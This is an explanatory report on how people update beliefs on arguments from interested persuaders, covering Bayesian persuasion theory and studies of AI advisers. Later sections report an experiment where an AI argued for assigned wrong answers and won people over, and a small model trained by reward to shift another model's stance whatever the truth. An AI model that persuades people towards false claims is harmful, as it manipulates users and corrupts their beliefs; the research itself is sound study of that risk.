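# How people update their beliefs on machine-generated arguments, and whether they can correct for a skilled persuader

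## What Bayes' rule asks of someone who hears an argument

Belief updating is the change in how probable a person thinks a claim is after new evidence arrives. Psychologists, economists and philosophers usually study it by comparing it with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change a particular person's belief. Arguments are difficult to treat as evidence because somebody chose to make them, usually with a conclusion already in mind. People have long asked how much a good argument from an interested party, such as a barrister or salesperson, should change a listener's belief, and how much it actually does. These questions matter more now that AI systems write arguments cheaply and in any quantity, for false claims as readily as for true ones.

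In this report, the persuader is a human or AI that argues for a fixed conclusion, whether or not it is true. The listener is the person whose belief the persuader tries to change. Her prior is the probability she gives the claim before hearing the evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards.

### The rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance, to borrow an illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003). The rule then reads:

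posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. When the prior and the ratio are both known, they determine the posterior, and researchers compare people's answers with this Bayesian benchmark.

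Strong evidence can leave a claim improbable. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000 died during that year, so an American picked at random had roughly a 0.9% chance of dying. Learning that this person was 75 or older multiplies the odds by about ten, but the posterior probability is still only 8%.

### An advocate who would argue either way

Suppose a claim has a prior of 50%, and an advocate will argue for it whether or not it is true. The advocate's support is then no evidence for the claim, but the quality of the argument can be, because good arguments are usually easier to find for true claims. Suppose also that the advocate finds a strong argument with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false.

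| What the listener hears | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| Weak argument | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 33% |

The right-hand column depends as much on the probabilities for a false claim as on what the advocate says. If the advocate could find a strong argument for a false claim 60% of the time, as often as for a true one, the same argument would deserve no weight.

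Before the advocate speaks, the listener can work out how likely each row is. A strong argument has a probability of 0.4 (half of 0.6 plus half of 0.2) and a weak one has a probability of 0.6. Her average belief afterwards is therefore 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33% = 50%, the same as her prior. This holds for any prior and any evidence. The claim can be true with the evidence present or true with the evidence absent. The probabilities of these two cases add up to the prior, and their sum is also the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), and economists call it the martingale property.

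So a listener who reasons correctly cannot expect an argument to move her, on average, towards the advocate's conclusion. She may still know which way she is more likely to move. In the example, her belief will probably fall by 17 points, but there is a smaller chance that it will rise by 25. Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, gives an extreme case in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019). Someone nearly sure of a universal law can be almost certain of becoming slightly surer, because that likely small gain is offset by a small chance of finding a counterexample, which would destroy the belief.

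Many people do not lower their confidence after a weak argument, as the table shows they should. In *The Bayesian Prisoners' Dilemma*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes the usual intuition that an article in favour of a claim will either make the reader more inclined to believe it or have no effect. If the listener in the example follows this intuition, she goes to 75% after a strong argument and stays at 50% after a weak one, so she averages 60%. She gains an average of ten points of confidence from an advocate who would have argued for the claim regardless, and a second advocate for the same side would add more.

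The persuader's expectations can differ from the listener's. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, proved that when two people start from different priors but agree on what the evidence would mean, each expects informative evidence to move the other towards their own view. In the example, an advocate who is 90% sure of the claim expects the listener to end up about 57% sure, while one who knows the claim is false expects her to end up about 42% sure. So if the listener has the right numbers, arguing for a false claim lowers her belief in it on average.

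### Is this argument stronger than I expected?

Much of the informal discussion of arguments made by people with a stake in the conclusion goes back to a parable in Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007). Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one of them holds a diamond. A clever arguer sells their services to whichever owner offers more, writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the foot of a page, then fills the space above it with every sign that favours box B. Yudkowsky concludes that the page is evidence only of which owner offered more.

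That is right about the bottom line, but too strong about the lines above it if they contain facts the listener did not have. For some time, Demski took the parable to mean that a listener should ignore a clever arguer's arguments altogether, but later came to think this absurd. The listener would have to reject a valid mathematical proof because its author had only searched for proofs on one side. Even a biased search cannot produce a valid proof of a falsehood, so the proof keeps its full force, though weaker arguments lose some of theirs. Demski advises listeners to estimate how convincing they would expect the case to be, given the amount of cherry-picking, and then update on the difference between that and the case they actually heard.

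Caplan gives the same advice when he tells readers to ask whether the evidence in any article they receive in the post is stronger or weaker than they would have expected. A mediocre case from a brilliant advocate should therefore lower belief. Suppose the advocate would find a strong argument with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. A listener who starts at 50% should then rise to only 70% if the advocate finds one, and fall to 8% if not. This assumes that the advocate was trying. Caplan reports thinking less of the "social justice" movement because a very intelligent acquaintance kept sending unimpressive links in its favour on Twitter, but links sent in passing are a poor sample of the best case anyone could build.

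Selective presentation, which means saying only true things, chosen because they favour one side, calls for the same care. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How probable is it that the coin favours heads? The answer depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

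- If the speaker picked those three flips before looking, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the answer is 89%.
- If the speaker names three heads whenever there are three to name, the ratio is about 1.4 and the answer is 59%.
- If the speaker lists every head, the other seven flips were tails, the ratio is 1/16 and the answer is 6%.

The sentence is true in every case. A listener who takes it at face value has assumed the reporting policy that most helps a persuader who wants her to believe in heads.

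Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing any unwelcome argument because somebody selected it. A listener who already knows her own side's best points learns little from an opponent's failure to mention them, and the facts the opponent did mention still count as evidence.

### Putting the source into the ratio

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat the reliability of a source within the same rule. The listener is unsure whether the source is reliable, so she averages over both possibilities:

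P(report | claim true) = P(report | claim true, source reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | claim true, source unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The listener estimates how likely she would be to hear this argument from this source if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false, then divides the first probability by the second. The resulting likelihood ratio combines the argument's content and its source. Their effects multiply, so better evidence adds more when the source is better.

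Doubt about a source's reliability therefore limits how far a single report can move a listener. Suppose she starts out 50% confident in a claim and thinks there is a 60% chance that the source is reliable. A reliable source would make the report with probability 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false, while an unreliable source would make it half the time either way. If she were certain the source was reliable, the likelihood ratio would be 99, and the report would raise her confidence to 99%. With her doubt included, the ratio is just under 4. Even if a reliable source were never wrong, the ratio would be exactly 4, so a single report could not raise her confidence above 80%.

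Persuasive skill, meaning how likely a persuader is to produce a strong-seeming argument when the claim is false, also pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. People can often recognise an unreliable source, such as a circular email, but a skilled argument for a falsehood looks like a good argument.

Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people intuitively combine source and content in this multiplicative way. They asked 97 sixth-form students in South Wales how convinced someone ought to be by short arguments. In one, a speaker argued that a new drug was safe because one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in *Science* or in a circular email. Ratings rose with the number of experiments and the quality of the source, and the combination of fifty experiments and *Science* was rated higher than the sum of the two effects would predict. So people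 seem to combine source and content in roughly the right pattern. A study of this kind can't show whether they update by the right amount, because nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a source such as a circular email.

### Three ways to be too confident

If the listener hears the strong argument from the original advocate and ends up 90% sure when the benchmark is 75%, any of three errors could be the cause.

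She may have misjudged the strength of the evidence. She knows the figures of 0.6 and 0.2, whose ratio is 3, but treats the argument as if the ratio were 9. This is called overinference. Underinference is the opposite error, treating evidence as weaker than it is.

Or she may have misjudged the source, thinking the advocate would find a strong argument for a false claim only about 7% of the time. Her arithmetic is then correct, since 0.6 divided by 0.067 is about 9, but her answer is wrong because her 7% estimate is wrong.

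Or she held a poor prior. She began at 75% when the information available to her supported 50%, weighed the argument correctly, and moved to 90%. (Giving a sound prior too little weight once new evidence arrives is a separate error, base-rate neglect.)

Her final belief is the same in all three cases, and the remedies differ considerably. Practice with probabilities might help with overinference, but it would not help a listener who has misjudged the advocate, because she needs to learn about the advocate. Laboratory tasks that state the prior and the probabilities can isolate errors in weighing evidence, but because they supply those numbers, they reveal little about how well people judge a source. Persuasion experiments record how far people's beliefs moved, but usually without a known likelihood ratio to compare the movement with.

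How far a listener should change her mind depends on her starting belief as well as the strength of the argument, so the size of the change alone does not show whether it was rational. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move her 25 points if she starts at 50% but only 6 if she starts at 90%, and a proof may justify moving to certainty. A small change can be as wrong as a large one. If she hears the argument with a ratio of 3 and moves from 50% to only 55%, she looks cautious, but she has treated the ratio as about 1.2.

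A long record of someone's beliefs gives stronger evidence of whether they follow Bayes' rule. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures movement as the sum of squared changes in belief, and uncertainty as the probability of the claim times the probability of its negation. It shows that for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who swings between 30% and 70% month after month without growing any surer is therefore probably making a mistake, even if each swing looks defensible. The test detects volatility more easily than stubbornness, because a single record can count against a person if it has enough movement, but not if its movements are very small.

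### When the advocate is a machine

So far, the listener has had the correct figures for her advocate. She has some basis for estimating them for human advocates, because she has heard people argue all her life, but she may have very little for an AI system. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In the first experiment, the adviser was an AI system. On the final question, which the participant had felt unsure about, participants agreed with the AI 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one.

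Those two percentages form a likelihood ratio of about 0.93, which takes an even prior to 48%. Since the gap between the two percentages could easily be chance, being won over by the AI was roughly no evidence that it was right. People did better on the first question they discussed, one they had felt confident about. In the first two experiments combined, when the AI disagreed with them on that question, it won them over 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.5. These numbers come from one set of puzzles, chosen because people find them hard, and would differ elsewhere. But participants started out less suspicious of the AI than these numbers warranted. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues found that trust in the AI tended to start high and fell only when people learned the correct answers afterwards. In a later experiment, participants trusted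 AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

A listener who learned to judge arguments by dealing with people can apply Bayes' rule perfectly to a machine's argument and still go wrong, because her estimate of the machine's skill is out of date. Warning her that the machine is trying to persuade her does not tell her how skilled it is. We do not yet know whether she can work that out, or protect herself without knowing it, when the machine is more capable than she supposed.

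## Theory: how a persuader moves a listener who reasons correctly, and one who errs

Although arguments do not shift a correct reasoner's belief on average, they can change her decisions. Many decisions depend on whether a belief passes some threshold, and a persuader who controls what evidence she sees can move her belief past it more often than full information would.

### The prosecutor and the judge

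*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% probable. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty.

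The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows the design, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the outcome in full. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation were perfect.

The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. The prior odds of guilt are 3/7 and the likelihood ratio of an incriminating result is 7/3, so the posterior odds are exactly 1 and the judge convicts all 60 incriminated defendants.

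She does this knowing that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her beliefs are correct throughout. She is 50% sure of guilt after the 60% of results that incriminate and certain of innocence after the other 40%, so her beliefs average 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the true share of guilty defendants. The prosecutor gains because he loses nothing when a result favours the defence, since she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. The best design for him therefore leaves her certain of innocence when she acquits and only just willing to convict when she convicts. If an incriminating result left her 60% sure, the prosecutor could loosen the test to incriminate more innocent people, and she would still convict everyone it incriminated.

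The prosecutor can gain from the choice of design because the judge convicts only when belief in guilt reaches a threshold. If the prosecutor's payoff rose in a straight line with the judge's belief, every design would give the same average payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method is to plot the persuader's payoff against the listener's belief, then draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The height of that curve at the prior is the most the persuader can get on average. Here the curve rises in a straight line from zero to certain conviction at a belief of 50%, so for priors up to 50% the best conviction rate is twice the prior. A prior of 10% would give 20% convictions.

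The judge is right about 70 defendants in 100 whether she listens or acquits everyone without an investigation, so she gains no accuracy from an investigation that could have revealed who was guilty. Extra suspicion wouldn't help, because her inferences are already right. Listening does change the kind of mistake she makes in the other 30 cases, where she convicts innocent people instead of freeing guilty ones.

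### Commitment

The example depends on the prosecutor being unable to alter or hide the result once it is in, a condition economists call commitment. If the prosecutor could announce an incriminating result whatever the tests found, the announcement would carry no information and the judge would go back to acquitting everyone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where the commitment assumption is roughly accurate. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. A software maker who offers a limited free trial lets the customer see both the test and the result. The outcome is the same under a slightly weaker assumption, where the prosecutor can withhold some findings but can only make claims the judge can verify, and the judge knows which investigation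 took place.

Someone who writes an argument usually makes no such promise, and the reader does not see the search behind it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader without commitment never gains more than one who has it, so no argument could get this judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. This limit holds only for the listeners the theory assumes, whom Kamenica (2019) describes in a review of the field as people who understand how the information is generated and react to it rationally. A listener who misjudges the persuader's skill does not meet the first condition.

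### A judge who makes mistakes

de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, keep the prosecutor rational and let the judge fail the second condition. They study listeners who "systematically distort" their beliefs, which has an exact meaning. For a given prior, the listener's posterior depends only on what the correct posterior would have been, and not on how the persuader packaged the evidence. Many of the errors that psychologists report fit this description. One formula, from the economist David Grether, covers several of them:

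posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Under Bayes' rule, both exponents equal 1. An α below 1 is base-rate neglect, a β below 1 is underinference, and a β above 1 is overinference.

A prosecutor who knows the judge's errors works out how strong the evidence must be for the judge to convict, and designs the investigation to produce evidence of exactly that strength. A judge with β = 0.5 needs a likelihood ratio of 5.4 instead of 2.3, so the prosecutor can incriminate only 18% of innocent defendants. A judge with α = 0.5 needs a ratio of only 1.5, so the prosecutor can incriminate 65% of them. The table gives the results for these two judges and two others, who are explained below it. The judge convicts all 30 guilty defendants in every row.

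| The judge | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 60 | 30 | 70% |
| Underinference (β = 0.5) | 43 | 13 | 87% |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | 76 | 46 | 54% |
| Base-rate neglect, evidence in two steps | 87 | 57 | 43% |
| Takes ten copies of one result for ten results | 94 | 64 | 36% |

The judges in the last three rows would do better to ignore the prosecutor and acquit everyone. The judge who underinfers does better than the one who reasons correctly, but only because the prosecutor knows she is hard to persuade and supplies better evidence. If the prosecutor ran the original investigation instead, this judge would convict nobody and be right 70% of the time.

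The two-step row comes from Kobayashi's *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), in which the prosecutor can run a second investigation after the judge has reacted to the first. Her belief after the first report becomes her prior for the second, so a judge who neglects priors makes the same mistake twice. With these numbers, the first report need not contain any evidence. Processing it moves her from 30% to 40% because she gives her low prior too little weight, and the second report then doesn't have to move her as far. The result assumes that she neglects the base rate again every time she hears a report, even one without evidence, which is a strong assumption about a real person. Splitting the evidence makes no difference when the listener's only error is in weighing evidence, and it doesn't help the persuader when the listener gives the prior too much weight.

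The last row shows correlation neglect, which means treating reports that share a source as independent. The prosecutor runs one test and presents the result ten times, and the judge multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio ten times. This error falls outside de Clippel and Zhang's main class because the judge's belief now depends on how the prosecutor presents the evidence. They cite a proof by Levy and colleagues that a persuader with enough related reports can get close to any outcome the persuader wants from such a listener. Of all the errors in the table, this one looks the most useful to a persuader who can easily restate one finding as ten different articles.

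### When errors protect the listener

De Clippel and Zhang show that errors do not always make people easier to manipulate. A persuader does worst with a listener who never changes her mind and best with one who believes whatever she hears. Between those extremes is a conservative listener, who moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. A persuader who cares only about what the listener does, like the prosecutor, always does worse as the listener becomes more conservative.

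A persuader who also cares about the truth may do better with a listener who errs. In de Clippel and Zhang's example, Abe gathers information for a manager who can give a new venture to Abe, give it to Bob, or drop it. Success and failure are equally likely. Abe gains 1 from leading a success and loses 2 from leading a failure, but the manager will prefer Bob if she becomes more than 80% sure of success. If she follows Bayes' rule, Abe has to keep the evidence vague enough to leave her at most 80% sure, and he expects to gain 0.25. If she moves only nine-tenths of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, Abe can let the evidence support 83% without losing the job, and he expects to gain 0.30. De Clippel and Zhang also prove that almost no two updating rules in their class can be ranked across all situations. For any such error, some persuaders would prefer a listener who makes it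 and others one who follows Bayes' rule.

An error can even benefit the person who makes it. Suppose that a product's value to a buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that she has an alternative worth 0.6. The seller decides how much to reveal. If the buyer follows Bayes' rule, the seller's best plan is to recommend the product whenever its value exceeds 0.2. Recommended products are then worth 0.6 on average, which is just enough to make her buy, and she does no better on average than if she had never listened. Now suppose the buyer is prejudiced against the product, and her estimate is always 40% of the way from the correct one to 0.3. The seller can persuade her only by restricting the recommendation to values above 0.6. She then buys only when the product is worth more than her alternative, and gets 0.68 on average.

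This gives some support to the habit of discounting what salespeople say, but the buyer benefits only if the seller knows about her prejudice and can respond with a more demanding recommendation that she will believe. If her estimates moved 60% of the way towards 0.3, nothing could persuade her to buy, and she would be back at 0.6.

A persuader who doesn't know the listener's errors is also more careful. If the prosecutor fears that the judge's belief may come out up to five percentage points too low, the safe design raises the correct posterior to 55% instead of 50%. Convictions fall from 60 to about 55 in 100, and the judge is right about 75% of the time. A persuader who can learn exactly how a particular listener reasons doesn't need that margin.

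### Supplying the interpretation

In all these models the persuader chooses what evidence the listener gets, and the listener already knows, or thinks she knows, what it means. In much persuasion, however, the facts are public and the persuader explains them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyses this case. The listener starts with a default interpretation, and the persuader offers another. The listener adopts whichever makes the known facts more probable, given her prior, and then updates by Bayes' rule as if that interpretation were correct.

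One of their examples is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed, and she starts out considering every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. By default she assumes, correctly, that the same success rate applies to all the companies, which gives the sixth a 57% chance. The persuader tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Under that account, the sixth has an 80% chance.

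If a single success rate applies to all five companies, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60, or 1.7%. If the rate was drawn afresh after the second company, the probability is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%. The false story makes this record five times as likely as the true one does, so the investor adopts it.

She gives the story far too much weight because she ignores how the persuader arrived at it. There were four places in the record where a change could have happened, and the persuader picked the best one after seeing the results. Suppose she had thought in advance that there was a 10% chance of a change, equally likely at each of the four places. Bayes' rule would then raise that chance to 20%, and her forecast for the sixth company would be 61%.

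The need to fit the facts does limit the persuader. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, a broker wants Pat to buy a fund that had high returns last year. Pat thinks that 20% of funds are good, and that good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time. On this view, high returns had a 35% chance of happening, and the fund is now 43% likely to be good. Pat will buy if that likelihood reaches 50%. If the broker says that only good funds have high returns, last year's result had at most a 20% chance of happening. That fits worse than Pat's own account, so Pat rejects it. The broker's best story is that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them about 19% of the time. This fits exactly as well as Pat's account and raises the likelihood that the fund is good to 57%, so Pat buys.

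That 57% is Pat's prior divided by the probability of the facts under Pat's own account (20% ÷ 35%). The same formula gives the ceiling for any claim in this model, so the ceiling is higher when the facts are less likely under the listener's own account. If the facts had a probability of 20% or less under Pat's account, the broker could have made Pat certain. Persuaders can therefore move listeners most where outcomes are largely random, as in financial markets. More data may not help the listener, because a longer record offers more places to find a pattern.

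Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the model to *Good to Great*, Jim Collins's business bestseller of 2001. Collins picked eleven companies whose shares had beaten the market for fifteen years after fifteen unremarkable ones, and explained what had changed inside them. The story that these companies had changed fitted the data available at the time eight times as well as the story that they had been lucky. Over the next two decades their shares did slightly worse than the market, and the story of change fits the full record 25% less well than luck does. The book was still among the five bestselling business books in 2016–17.

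This kind of persuasion can leave the listener worse off on average than if she had heard nothing, which cannot happen to a judge who follows Bayes' rule. Because the persuader chooses the interpretation after seeing the facts, the listener's average posterior need not equal her prior. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies persuaders who supply several interpretations before the facts are in, and works out how far they can shift beliefs. A politician might say before an election that a win would show the public's support and that a loss would show fraud. Whichever result arrives, one of the stories fits it well. A listener who adopts the better-fitting story can end up more convinced of the politician's legitimacy in both cases, which could not happen if she held to a single interpretation.

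Taken together, the assumptions about this listener are extreme. She never thinks of an alternative explanation herself, does not consider how plausible an interpretation was before she saw the facts, and does not allow for the persuader's motives. Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite evidence that people make too little allowance for motives, and they also relax some of the assumptions. If the listener demands a better fit from persuaders with an obvious interest, she reacts less to all data, including data she should learn from, and persuaders can still mislead her. If she averages the interpretations instead of choosing one, she becomes harder to persuade in some situations and easier in others. Their model also implies that a persuader with a varied audience does better by sending each listener a private message than by making one public case, because people with different priors will accept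 different stories.

### Why correct reasoners can disagree about the same evidence

Listeners also bring their own interpretations, which can differ without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a company publishes a study that finds its product safe. Ann thinks companies publish what they find, so such a study is four times as likely to appear if the product is safe as if it isn't. Beth thinks companies pay for safety studies mainly when they have something to hide, so this one is half as likely to appear if the product is safe. If both start out 50% confident that the product is safe, applying Bayes' rule correctly takes Ann to 80% and Beth to 33%.

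Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia call this rational polarisation in *Change My View*. They cite Jern, Chang and Kemp's result that it is "not only possible but relatively common" among reasoners who hold several connected beliefs. In their own minimal model, evidence affects a claim only through a background belief, such as whether the source is reliable. Suppose the claim is 90% probable if the source is reliable and 50% probable if not. Two people who end up 80% and 30% sure of the source's reliability will then be 20 points apart on the claim, despite seeing the same evidence. This model produces a lasting gap, but for people to move in opposite directions, as Ann and Beth do, they must disagree about which way the evidence points.

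Their opening example is the US Senate hearing of September 2018, where Christine Blasey Ford testified that Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh had assaulted her, and he denied it. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans told pollsters they were unsure whom to believe. Days later, 22% were unsure, while 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The polls fit rational polarisation and party loyalty equally well, because nobody measured what people had assumed about the two witnesses.

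The same difficulty affects any study in which people resist an argument or move away from it. A low opinion of the source could justify resistance, and some set of background beliefs would justify almost any reaction, so the reaction alone does not show whether people are rational. To find out, a researcher has to measure those beliefs separately or fix them by design.

A persuader can also try to shift a listener's background beliefs. Freeborn and colleagues analysed 3,051 discussions on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were associated with more changes of mind, while direct challenges and evasions were associated with fewer. Replies that a language model had labelled as using logic and evidence also did slightly worse than others. Freeborn and colleagues suggest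 that a concession brings the two sides' background beliefs closer together, so that later evidence counts for more. They accept that politeness or the choice of topic could explain the pattern. The labels also came from a language model, with little human checking. If they are right about the mechanism, any persuader could use it, since conceding a minor point is easy whether or not the main claim is true.

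### Language models in the prosecutor's role

Most of this theory assumes that the persuader can find the best investigation or the best story without effort. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) argues that the economics is missing this effort, and that the amount of computation a brain or a machine needs to produce a persuasive message largely determines when and where persuasion happens. Language models have greatly reduced that effort, so it matters how well they can find investigations and stories that persuade.

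*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested this on 475 debatable claims from existing collections of arguments and online debates. One language model argued for a claim, and another gave its stance on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The listener in the main tests was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The strongest persuader, a reasoning model from early 2025 called DeepSeek-R1, moved the listener by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. With a small Llama model as persuader, the averages were 0.04 and 0.42. Today's leading models are far more capable than any of these.

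This study tested persuasion on language models, not people. Its 45 human participants read 149 transcripts and, on the whole, judged the listening model's changes of stance reasonable. The size of those changes also depended heavily on which model was listening. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B, another small model, by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama.

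The set-up also differs from the prosecutor's in ways that affect what the scores mean. The persuading model wrote arguments, whereas the prosecutor has to choose an investigation, disclose its design and report the result truthfully. In Cheng and You's training experiments, the persuader knows the true state of the world and can send any message it likes, so there is no commitment. The claims are matters of opinion with no known likelihood ratios, so there is no Bayesian benchmark for the listener. A seven-point stance is not a probability, but an average shift of more than a point in the persuader's favour suggests that these listeners differed greatly from the judge in the theory, whose average belief stays at her prior. Cheng and You say that language models are imperfect stand-ins for rational listeners.

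They then trained a still smaller model, with three billion parameters, by rewarding it whenever the listener moved toward its position. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points against the Llama model used in training. Against Mistral-7B, which was not used in training, the gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67, so some of what it learned applied to more than one listener.

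## Theory: when the listener does not know how skilled the persuader is

The judge knew exactly how the prosecutor's investigation worked, but someone reading an argument from an unfamiliar AI system doesn't know how the system produced it. She has to use the same text to assess both whether the claim is true and how easily the system could have argued for it if it were false.

### Dividing the surprise

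The ordinary advocate from the first example finds a strong argument with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose there are also highly skilled persuaders, whose probabilities are 0.95 and 0.9. Their ratio is only 1.06, so a strong argument from one of them is very weak evidence that the claim is true.

A listener starts out 50% confident in a claim and hears a series of strong arguments for it. If she is certain that the persuader has ordinary skill, she multiplies her odds by 3 after each argument. After five, her odds are 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

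Now suppose she began by giving high skill a 10% chance. She has to average over both kinds of persuader, so the probabilities of hearing n strong arguments in a row are:

P(n strong | claim true) = 0.9 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ

P(n strong | claim false) = 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ

After one argument, the totals are 0.635 if the claim is true and 0.27 if it is false, so the listener's belief in the claim is 0.635 ÷ (0.635 + 0.27) = 70%. After five arguments, the totals are 0.147 and 0.059, and her belief is 71%. The terms for a highly skilled persuader now make up 0.136 of the combined 0.207, so she thinks there is a 66% chance that the persuader is highly skilled.

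| Strong arguments in a row | Belief if certain of ordinary skill | Belief if high skill had a 10% chance | Probability she then gives high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 70% | 20% |
| 2 | 90% | 78% | 32% |
| 3 | 96% | 78% | 44% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 75% | 55% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 71% | 66% |

The listener's belief in the claim falls after the third argument, even though every argument is strong. An ordinary advocate would produce five strong arguments in a row only 8% of the time for a true claim, while a highly skilled persuader would do so 59% of the time for a false one. The surprising run of strong arguments could mean that the claim is true or that the persuader is more skilled than she thought, and she gives more weight to the second explanation as the run gets longer.

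A weak argument can therefore raise her belief. If she has heard four strong arguments and the fifth is weak, her belief rises from 75% to 87%. A highly skilled persuader would rarely give a weak argument, so the fifth suggests that this one is less skilled, which makes the four strong arguments better evidence.

The calculation assumes that the arguments are independent once the claim's truth and the persuader's skill are fixed. Five arguments that all rest on the same study break this assumption. If they only restate one another, they count as one argument, and the two listeners should stop at 75% and 70%.

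The less likely she thought high skill was at the start, the more slowly she corrects herself. If she gave it a 1% chance instead of 10%, her belief rises to 94% after four strong arguments and falls to 77% after ten. If she gave it no chance, she never corrects herself, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability, and zero times anything is zero. She is then a misspecified listener, meaning that the possibilities she considers don't include the true one. If a highly skilled persuader argues to her for a false claim, she has a 59% chance of hearing five strong arguments in a row and ending up 99.6% sure of it, even though she makes no arithmetic mistakes.

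She might still notice that something is wrong, because on her assumptions five strong arguments in a row had only a 4% chance. But Bayes' rule only compares the possibilities she started with. To make use of that low probability, she has to ask whether any of those possibilities fits the evidence and be willing to add another.

### Quality and gaming ability

Economists have studied the same problem in credit scores, school tests and web searches. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action. The observer sees only the resulting action. When the stakes rise or gaming gets easier, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. In an argument, the natural action corresponds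 to the case an honest speaker would make, and gaming ability corresponds to persuasive skill.

What should the observer do about it? In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik give her a simple rule: her estimate is a constant plus a weight β times the action she sees. People respond to that weight:

action = natural action + m × β × gaming ability

The parameter m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. In the paper's example, a weight of 1 is correct for data collected before anyone had a reason to manipulate them. Once the observer uses that weight, people start manipulating the data and the weight becomes too high. If she keeps re-estimating it, she may settle on 0.7, which is correct for the data people produce when she uses 0.7.

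Frankel and Kartik prove that she would do better to commit to a lower weight, say 0.6, even though the resulting data would justify about 0.75. The lower weight reduces the benefit of gaming, so people game less and the data become more informative. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated, these figures imply that a weight of 1 leaves 87% of the squared error she would have with no data, a weight of 0.7 leaves 30%, and a weight of 0.6 leaves 27%.

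So a listener can have a reason to update their beliefs less than the evidence warrants, but only if their policy affects the persuader. A company that screens thousands of applications might change how applicants write them, but one reader who resolves to be hard to persuade will not change how a developer trains a chatbot.

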